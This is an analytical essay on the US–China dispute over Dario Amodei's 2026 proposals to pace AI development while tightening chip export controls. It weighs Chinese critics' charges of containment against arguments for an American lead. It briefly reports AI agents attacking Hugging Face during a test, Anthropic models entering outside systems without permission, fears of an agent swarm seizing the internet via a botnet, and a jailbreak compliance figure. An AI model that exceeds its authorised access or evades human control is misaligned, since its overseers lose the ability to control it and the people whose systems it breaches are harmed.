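Several Chinese scholars and analysts made narrower points. Most of their comments appeared in Global Times, whose reporters chose whom to quote, so agreement among those quoted is weaker evidence than it seems.

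### The argument

Put together, these writers and speakers make five claims:

1. American proposals ask China to cooperate on safety while denying it advanced chips.
2. Amodei says openly that he wants to widen America's lead.
3. The restrictions are spreading from hardware to software and models.
4. A few American companies are drafting the rules before anyone invites China.
5. Those companies profit if Chinese open-weight competitors get weaker.

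Critics draw two conclusions from this. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen Qingrui that AI governance "should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages". He was objecting to what the rules would do, whatever their intent. Global Times' editorial *Targeting China's AI* went further and claimed that the plan's "true purpose" was to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

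Xin's conclusion is much harder to rebut than the editorial's, which requires evidence about what people wanted. An American official could be sincere about the danger and still write rules that leave China permanently behind, and China would have good reason to refuse them.

### Cooperation without chips

Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and in the same essay he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, called these positions contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

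Amodei wants China to accept limits on AI while the United States withholds the chips China would need to catch up. These aims are not strictly contradictory, because rivals can cooperate on one thing while withholding another. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated limits on nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. But those two countries had roughly comparable arsenals, whereas China is behind in AI.

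Suppose American laboratories are a year ahead and both countries pause development for six months to work on safety. Both get the same reduction in risk, and the Americans are still a year ahead when development resumes. But if the chip controls work as Amodei hopes, Chinese laboratories will restart with less compute than they could otherwise have bought, and the gap will grow. A Chinese negotiator would sign such an agreement only if they were very worried about accidents or very confident that the chip controls would fail.

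Amodei also limited what the American side would give up. According to a Reuters report that Chen Qingrui cites, he said democracies should slow down only as much as they can without losing American companies' lead over China. Under those terms, China would have to agree to stay behind the United States, which would never have to risk losing its lead.

If Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

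Some forms of cooperation don't require chips. Two governments can report incidents to each other, compare methods of testing models, or help keep dangerous models away from criminals. A China Daily editorial, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, said the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone" and named their planned AI safety dialogue as an opportunity. The incident channel they agreed on later in September is this modest kind of cooperation.

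Lee's question is much harder to answer for a joint slowdown. One possible answer is to give China more chips as it accepts inspections and limits. Global Times expected the United States to do the reverse, "choking off China first" and then negotiating from a stronger position. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, as reported in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). His chip controls make that refusal less dangerous for the United States but also more likely.

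### An openly stated lead

Amodei's chip measures are containment. He wrote explicitly that, done well, they would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" during the three to five years when he expected AI to matter most in geopolitics.

The editorial's phrase "hidden agenda" does not fit Amodei's essay. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in it, and Amodei openly stated the aim, the means and the period in which he expected them to matter, though one can object to all of these.

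The editorial writers' argument depends on inferring that the danger is an excuse because he wants an advantage. That does not follow, since a proposal can seek an advantage and still address a real danger.

Chinese officials have described several of the same dangers. Chen's second risk is that AI has sped up finding software flaws and writing malicious programs, and he cited two American models as examples, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that attack and defence were entering a stage of "AI against AI" and that this seriously endangered China's critical infrastructure. So Chen, China's minister of state security, largely believed the most important factual claim Anthropic made in 2026, that its model was unusually good at hacking.

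Two other Chinese warnings came before Amodei's essay, so they cannot have been replies to it. In July Xi Jinping asked an international AI conference in China how safety could be guaranteed "when algorithms take part in decisions", as quoted in People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026). On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, told reporters that AI posed five main kinds of security risk, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chinese standards officials raised the subject again on 14 September, two days after the essay, when they released an updated safety framework. It calls for vigilance about whether AI's development "may exceed human anticipation and control", in the translation The Straits Times quotes. Even the Global Times editorial lists "the danger of technological runaway" among the challenges facing all of humanity.

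The agreement is only partial. Most of Chen's six risks involve hostile people, such as propagandists, hackers, spies and foreign armies, and none of the six is mainly about an AI system escaping its makers' control. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that technology companies have a short-term incentive to make AI look "more powerful, mysterious, and even dangerous than it actually is", but he still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously.

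Chinese critics make a better argument when they accept that AI systems might act on their own but question why slowing China in particular is the answer. The best-known cases of 2026 happened at American companies. Chen Qingrui lists four incidents in which Anthropic's models got into real outside systems without permission during tests, and cites OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. A chip embargo on China would have prevented none of this. Amodei can answer that a lead gives American companies room to slow down, but then the case for the embargo depends on whether they do slow down.

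Global Times also claimed that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The editorial cited higher "trial-and-error costs", presumably meaning that Chinese developers working alone would repeat mistakes others had learned to avoid. That possibility is a good reason to share safety research and accident reports, but a weak reason to sell chips, since a laboratory doesn't need more chips to learn from others' mistakes. The editorial offers no evidence of how large the effect would be.

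The slowdown is the part of the essay that least fits the accusation of containment. An American who wanted only to hold China back would have no reason to slow American laboratories, and Trump rejected the idea partly because he thought it would put the lead at risk. Amodei's condition about preserving the lead reduces the disadvantage to the American side but doesn't remove it, because slowing down would still use up part of the lead.

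### From chips to software and models

China Daily argued that American restrictions were shifting to software because the curbs on chips and equipment had failed. It cited as evidence DeepSeek and Kimi K3, Chinese models that perform well at a much lower cost.

Anthropic asked for restrictions on both chips and access to models in May, and Amodei asked for both again in September. He also wanted Washington to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, which would close a gap in the existing chip controls. The proposals therefore add software restrictions to tighter hardware restrictions, rather than "shifting" from one to the other. This supports the Chinese case better than China Daily's own version does, because a wider set of restrictions leaves China fewer ways around them.

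The measures critics cite are not equally good evidence of containment. Global Times named three: the chip ban, the crackdown on distillation and stronger security against the theft of model weights (the parameters that make up a trained model). The chip ban explicitly targets China. Security against theft also protects against criminals, disgruntled employees and every other government, and anyone worried about dangerous models should want it. The third risk Chen lists is that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, so he can hardly object in principle to a company protecting its own. The crackdown on distillation is in between, because the accusations are mostly about Chinese companies but the practice is common everywhere.

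Chen's complaint about closed-source ecosystems is even weaker evidence of containment. Anthropic withholds the weights of its Claude models from American customers too. It may do so to protect its profits or to prevent misuse, but it would do the same if China had no AI industry.

The critics are also inconsistent about how much the restrictions matter. Global Times called containing China "a delusion fundamentally impossible to realize", while Chen treated foreign technology controls as a national security risk that requires intensive research into chips and other core technologies. This does not refute the charge, because a failed attempt at containment is still an attempt. But if the controls have no effect, China gives up little by cooperating while they remain in place, and the problem Lee identified mostly disappears, though Chen's reaction suggests he thinks the controls do harm China.

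### A club with the rules already written

China Daily wrote that the proposed coordination of three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI, sounded like a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

The order of Amodei's proposed steps gives the paper's case some support. He proposed coordination first among companies, then with the United States and other democracies, which would try to bring China under similar limits. Whoever writes the first version of a rule usually has more influence over it than those who join later. If American companies decide which capabilities count as dangerous and which inspectors to trust, the definitions might suit American products. Global Times made the same complaint about Pax Silica, a group of countries that Washington assembled without China to secure supplies of chips and other technology.

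But there were hardly any rules to object to. Musk's public endorsement was "Dario is right", and Altman promised that OpenAI would take similar steps. China Daily called this a "coordinated play", but three executives agreeing in public within a few hours does not show that they had arranged anything beforehand. The executives had also asked for government help and not received it. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Stan said the Commerce Ministry had treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The ministry had a point about chips, because the controls Amodei defended were already American policy, but not about the slowdown.

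The sequence could also have an innocent explanation. Amodei can commit his own company on the day he publishes an essay, but he cannot negotiate with China, and American companies had little to offer Chinese ones until they had agreed on something among themselves. The warning about a club was premature as a description of September 2026, but it is reasonable for any later negotiation, when China could ask to help write the definitions and see whether the Americans agree.

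### Who profits

The claim about profit relies on inference more than the others do. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic's closed ones on cost, performance and popularity with developers. She concluded that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models and technology to protect his company's advantage.

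Her description of the market is sound. Hugging Face reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on its platform, more than the American share, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Price is also a serious problem for Anthropic. Science and Technology Daily cites an analysis by the American company Morph in which producing 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with comparable OpenAI models, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. Anthropic would clearly gain if its customers had fewer cheap Chinese alternatives.

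This evidence does not establish Xiao's conclusion about motive, because Anthropic would gain from the restrictions whatever Amodei's reasons were. The comparison with OpenAI further complicates her argument, because a company worried mainly about price would also worry about a domestic rival, which the restrictions on China would not affect.

China Daily made a broader accusation, that the proposals were meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. Global Times cited as evidence of the last aim the timing of Amodei's essay, which appeared the day after news that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that Anthropic could present any weakness in its revenue growth as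 responsible behaviour.

The timing might help explain why Amodei called for a slowdown in September. It does not explain the restrictions on China that he attached to his plan, because Anthropic had already recommended chip controls and penalties for distillation in May. But the earlier recommendation does support the critics in another way, since it suggests that Amodei wanted these restrictions with or without a slowdown. It is therefore reasonable to judge them separately, as policies for keeping ahead of China, rather than as a necessary part of a safety plan.

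Global Times listed Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power, including a $45 billion agreement with the data-centre company Nscale and more than $100 billion promised to Amazon's cloud business over ten years, and argued that a company that believed in slowing down would behave differently. These purchases are better evidence than profit because Anthropic chose to make them. They are not conclusive, since the company also needs computing power to serve existing customers and do safety research, and Amodei wanted its competitors to slow down with it. They also help show whether he meant what he said about slowing down, but are weak evidence of whether he was trying to contain China.

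If profit proved a motive, it would count against the Chinese side as well. Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'* summarises a Global Times report claiming that Chinese open-source models have passed 10 billion downloads. The Global Times report also describes Xi's proposal for an open-source AI community among the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa but not the United States. Chinese developers would probably gain users from it. Xi may still believe what he says about sharing the technology with poorer countries, and Amodei deserves the same benefit of the doubt.

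## The American case that safety requires a lead over China

Amodei defended chip controls long before he asked anyone to slow down, and his first argument for them was about power. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips by then, but China might not. If China did get them, he expected a "bipolar world" in which it might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, and he reasoned that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but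 not $100 billion.

He did not argue in that essay that a lead would make AI safer to build, but Anthropic did in May 2026, in the policy paper with two scenarios. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In September Amodei went further and treated the lead as a limit on how much American companies could slow down.

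These texts contain three independent arguments: a lead allows more time for safety work, it gives Washington leverage over Beijing, and an authoritarian lead would be dangerous in itself.

### The three-step plan

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a badly aligned swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

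The plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier AI company takes in a team of them, from METR for example. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess alignment, including during training.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
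3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

His China measures, which cover chips and chipmaking equipment, smuggling, foreign data centres, distillation and the theft of model weights, are meant to preserve a large lead and are not a separate step. He called that lead "a key part of pacing within democracies", in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

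Amodei also ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, as Kumari (2026) recounts in *AI slow down*. The easiest would forbid certain dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Harder ones would require tests of powerful models for acute risks, a global standards body and perhaps a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thought a broad limit on the pace of AI would be much harder still, because each side would gain so much by cheating. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope so narrow that cheating would not give either side a decisive military advantage.

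### The November essay

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei added export controls to the third step, describing it as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His September summary of the step did not include that phrase. The demand was not new, but a Chinese negotiator would reasonably conclude that chips were not on offer in return for cooperation.

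He also outlined the rest of the plan for Congress as a law with at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a new frontier model to help build the next one until 60 to 90 days after training it, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of the essay. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

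Amodei was also less anxious about China than in September. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security export-control bills. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

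### How much time a lead buys

Simple arithmetic is enough to test the argument about time. Measure the American lead in months, where one month means the progress a laboratory makes in a month at its normal pace. Call the lead L. For the next T months the leader advances at speed s and the follower at speed f, with 1 as the normal pace. At the end the lead is

L + (s − f)T

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the American lead is 6 months (L = 6) and that American laboratories work at half speed (s = 0.5) for two years (T = 24) while Chinese laboratories continue at their usual speed (f = 1). The lead becomes 6 − 12 = −6 months, so China draws level after one year and is 6 months ahead after two. To avoid finishing behind, the Americans need China to work at no more than 75% of its usual speed. The American lead grows only if China works at less than half speed.

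If the follower keeps its full pace, each month of delay by the leader shortens the lead by a month, so a lead of L months allows L months of delay. Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Against a full-pace follower, that would use up a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same range that Anthropic named as its goal in May. Anthropic did not explain its figure this way, but the calculation makes clear why Amodei wants a larger lead than the present one.

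Most estimates put the present American lead at about half a year or a little more. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, and Sacks has said six to nine. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says only "several months or more". Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. In January 2025 he had judged that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to American models seven to ten months older. Although that judgement covered only one model, it suggests that the gap has not changed dramatically in nearly two years.

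With a lead of six and a half months, American laboratories could work at half speed for 13 months before China, working at full speed, caught up. That would give them an extra six and a half months for safety work, about half the shorter period Amodei hoped for.

The formula treats speeds as constant, but a country with better AI might do AI research faster. Amodei relied on this in 2025 when he suggested that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. But that process is recursive self-improvement, which he now wants to slow, and American laboratories cannot restrain it while also counting on it to keep them ahead.

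### A follower that copies

China's speed in AI probably depends partly on America's. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Amodei guessed that developers were getting about four times more from the same compute each year. At that rate, a 16-fold shortage should leave a Chinese laboratory about two years behind, rather than six months. This estimate is very rough because national totals do not show how much compute any one laboratory has, but something is evidently making up much of the difference.

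ChinaTalk attributes a good part of China's closeness to the United States in AI to "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind the leader and faces less wind. Chinese laboratories distill American models, adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved, train cheaply on the same specialised datasets and read what researchers in San Francisco publish. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help. This estimate is less certain than the measured gap because nobody can observe how China would have done without the help.

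Suppose, again only for illustration, that half of China's progress comes from following the American laboratories and that this half slows in step with them. Then f = 0.5 + 0.5s. If the Americans slow to half speed, China slows to 0.75 and catches up after two years. The 6-month lead then allows 12 months of delay instead of 6. The table extends the example, with L = 6, s = 0.5 and T = 24 throughout.

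| What happens to the follower | f | American lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its full pace | 1 | −6 months |
| Half its progress comes from copying the slowed leader | 0.75 | 0 |
| It can no longer copy at all | 0.5 | 6 months |
| It cannot copy, and a chip shortage halves its remaining progress | 0.25 | 12 months |

Amodei wants his measures against distillation and chip exports to produce something like the last two rows. In a July statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, he wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them.

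ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would eliminate a sizable part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips falls behind less than one might expect. If that is right, Washington could regulate American laboratories without first reaching an agreement with China.

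Copying also changes the effect of delaying releases. If copying puts China six months further ahead than it would otherwise be, and American companies release everything six months later, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. A newsletter post, mtslive's *America First*, makes a similar argument but calls it speculation, and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American models. Delaying release, however, guards only against the risks of public use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

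### Leverage

Anthropic wrote in May that the prospects for talks with China are best when the United States has a large advantage. In its favourable scenario, the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Amodei argued similarly in September that a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. There is some sense in this, because a government has more reason to accept limits on a race if it expects to lose.

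However, the United States cannot use the same months of its lead both to slow down AI development and to bargain with China. The more American laboratories slow down, the less of a lead Washington has to bargain with, and none remains if China catches up. A two-year lead might be enough for both purposes, but a six-month lead probably would not be.

It is also unclear what Washington would offer if chips are ruled out. An American slowdown would be a valuable offer to Beijing, but Part 2 asks Congress to impose one without waiting for anything in return.

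The nuclear precedents also offer little support for the leverage argument. The United States had a nuclear monopoly when the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, and the two countries agreed on missile limits only in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. A defender of the argument could answer that Soviet leaders refused because they expected to have their own bomb soon, and that a China without chips could not expect to catch up. That answer is reasonable, but it requires controls tight enough to convince Beijing of this.

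The United States and China agreed in September on an incident hotline, which Amodei praised in Part 2, when the American lead was roughly half a year. Modest agreements like this evidently do not require a lead of 12 to 24 months. If leverage matters, it matters for more ambitious agreements, such as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

### A Chinese lead as the danger

The remaining argument does not depend on anyone slowing down. Anthropic wrote that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this need. It also asked readers to imagine that a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first and given the Communist Party first use of the model's hacking capabilities.

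Amodei made the military version of the argument in September (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He argued that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He said he and Treasury Secretary Bessent agreed on this. Four days before the essay appeared, Bessent had said that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

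Fear of a Chinese lead supports export controls and faster American development equally well. It is not by itself a reason to slow down, and Bessent was not calling for a slowdown. To argue for pacing AI development as well as for keeping a lead, Amodei needs the separate claim that AI is dangerous in American hands too.

Anthropic supported its claim about Chinese carelessness with figures. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences in disclosure and in refusing malicious users are real, but they do not show which country's companies are better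 at controlling their own agents. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, "carefully preventing" sounds too generous, though Chinese companies may have had similar failures without disclosing them.

Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but treating it as a tool the state controls when he discusses China. The criticism is only partly fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes allows for both possibilities. But the two possibilities call for different remedies, because which country leads matters much less if nobody can control the system.

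### How far ahead is far enough

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, heard several people in Washington say that the United States should get further ahead so that it would be more comfortable with pacing. She asked them how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer. She suspects that in practice the answer is always "further". She notes that evaluations over the last year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win.

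The size of the American lead is hard to judge partly because people measure different things. Hindustan Times reports that the 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. That sounds tiny, while a gap of six and a half months sounds considerable. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. Bauschard prefers to compare specific capabilities. China might have AI in more factories and vehicles while the United States has the better model for mathematics, but neither advantage would determine who would win a war. A concrete capability would matter more, such as the ability to launch a cyberattack that the other side can't detect or recover from.

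Anthropic has partly answered this. It named 12 to 24 months as a goal, and it distinguished the quality of models from how widely a country uses them at home and sells them abroad. It did not say at what point the United States should start to slow down. A government could use the formula to choose that point. It would estimate how much extra time safety researchers need and how much of its rival's progress depends on copying, then calculate the lead it must have at the start. Both estimates would be uncertain, but the government would at least commit to a number, which it would not do by seeking a lead "as large as possible", as Amodei put it in September.

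Part 2 partly fixes this, because Amodei no longer says reasonable precautions must wait for a bigger lead. Mowshowitz would go further, because he thinks the American lead is larger in practice than Amodei believes, especially since China would have to advance the frontier by itself after catching up.

### How a lead looks from Beijing

An American lead in AI can create a typical security dilemma, because the advantage that reassures Washington can frighten Beijing. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, on how China might respond. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming lead "could look like a closing window" to them.

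The worry is more plausible because Amodei wrote in 2025 that the United States and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead" over everyone else, in AI and in other areas. A Chinese planner who believed him would have good reason to act early. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, makes a milder complaint in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He grants that the export controls may be sound but thinks such hostile language makes it harder for Western governments to cooperate with China, and he would prefer to stress what both countries stand to lose.

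Anthropic replies that China began investing heavily in chips years before the American controls, so the controls did not create its ambition to be independent. It also argues that parity is dangerous too, because two countries at nearly the same level both have reason to cut corners. The first reply does not rule out that the controls added to Beijing's fears. The second is stronger, though it applies more to accidents than to a deliberate attack on Taiwan.

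Amodei also wrote in 2025 that the aim was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. Beijing has little reason to take this on trust. The assurance would be more believable if the United States offered China those benefits in practice, or if it visibly used its lead to slow down.

### Whether the leader would slow down

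The argument about time assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude would be six generations away from the level of capability that worries him, so the waits would total 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

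Amodei calls the waiting period "a first small step" and an experiment. The six-week delay to pretraining is a larger sacrifice. If every leading American company did the same, it would use up roughly a fifth of a lead of six and a half months. But not all of them did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The American lead over China depends on whichever American company is in front, so if Anthropic waits by itself, it does not use up that lead and can only fall behind Google or OpenAI.

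This is a good reason to want a law, which would bind them all. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months over the same six generations. The real delay would be shorter, for the same reason as before, but if it came close to that, it would exceed the present American lead. Congress could then pass the law only if it believed China would slow down as well or was willing to let China catch up.

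## The American case that safety rules help China or the largest companies

Opponents of a law like the one Amodei wants usually make two arguments. The race argument is that rules would slow American laboratories while Chinese ones continued as before. The capture argument is that rules would protect the biggest AI companies from smaller competitors and open-weight models. Vice President JD Vance combined the two arguments at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

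Either argument can be right while the other is wrong. A six-month halt for every American laboratory would use up most of the country's lead over China without favouring any company. An expensive paperwork rule might ruin startups without reducing that lead, because startups rarely train the strongest models. The race argument holds only if rules slow American developers significantly and China avoids a similar delay. The capture argument depends on compliance being harder for small firms than for large ones, or on rules that developers of open-weight models cannot follow at all.

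### Slowing down while China continues

Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read*). But *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as adding that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

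Some of Vance's supporters would have agreed with him even if China had no AI industry. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, praised his speech as a case for "permissionless innovation". This is the view that developers should be free to try things without asking first, and that governments should write rules once they can see actual harm. The precautionary approach, which R Street associates with Europe, puts the rules first. Competition with China makes permissionless innovation more attractive to security officials, but the idea is older than that competition and applies to new technology in general.

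The administration turned the speech into policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to check whether any rested on theories of liability that burden AI innovation. States could still pass "prudent" laws, but the plan did not define the term.

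The plan also says a good deal about safety. It acknowledges that people poorly understand the inner workings of frontier systems, and it recommends federal research into controlling them and better methods for testing them. Most of this work would fall to the government and very little to developers. The clearest exception is a recommendation, unrelated to catastrophic risk, that federal agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

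The administration also rejected global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, stated this position at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Amodei's call for a slowdown in September had little chance in Washington. Two days later, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told him that the United States had to beat China and that AI would not take over the world. According to Mint, he also said that critics were playing into the hands of people who did not want AI to succeed, possibly including China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not take the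 lead on AI safety rules.

Trump and Bessent made different arguments. If the danger is a hoax, as Trump said, a safety rule is a waste of effort whatever China does. Bessent allowed that AI may be dangerous but considered a Chinese lead the greater danger. His argument is stronger because new evidence about AI risk does not refute it outright. Someone who accepts it still has to weigh the two dangers, though, and might sometimes conclude that a safety rule is justified.

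Trump moved towards Bessent's version in November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, though he did not name a guardrail he would accept. He told CBS that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that at a summit in Shenzhen later that month he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but added that "we have to watch it".

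### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to an answer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from breaking into other systems.
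2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also promised to meet and set common standards. They accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

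The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and was described as "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose who inspects it and how. Vance presented this as a virtue, saying the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

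In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine new models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that in September he "apparently went in the other direction", towards a scheme, also voluntary, that he called self-policing. The new Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

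By signing the one-page accord, Trump accepted that companies can adopt internal controls and outside audits without losing the race to China. The remaining dispute is whether the law should require these measures, and the race argument is weaker there. If a voluntary audit barely slows a company down, a similar audit required by law should not slow it much more. Officials can reasonably worry that a statute would be slower to change than the accord, or that regulators would add to it. But a voluntary promise is easiest to drop when a competitor is about to release something better, which is when an audit would be most useful.

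### How much speed a rule costs

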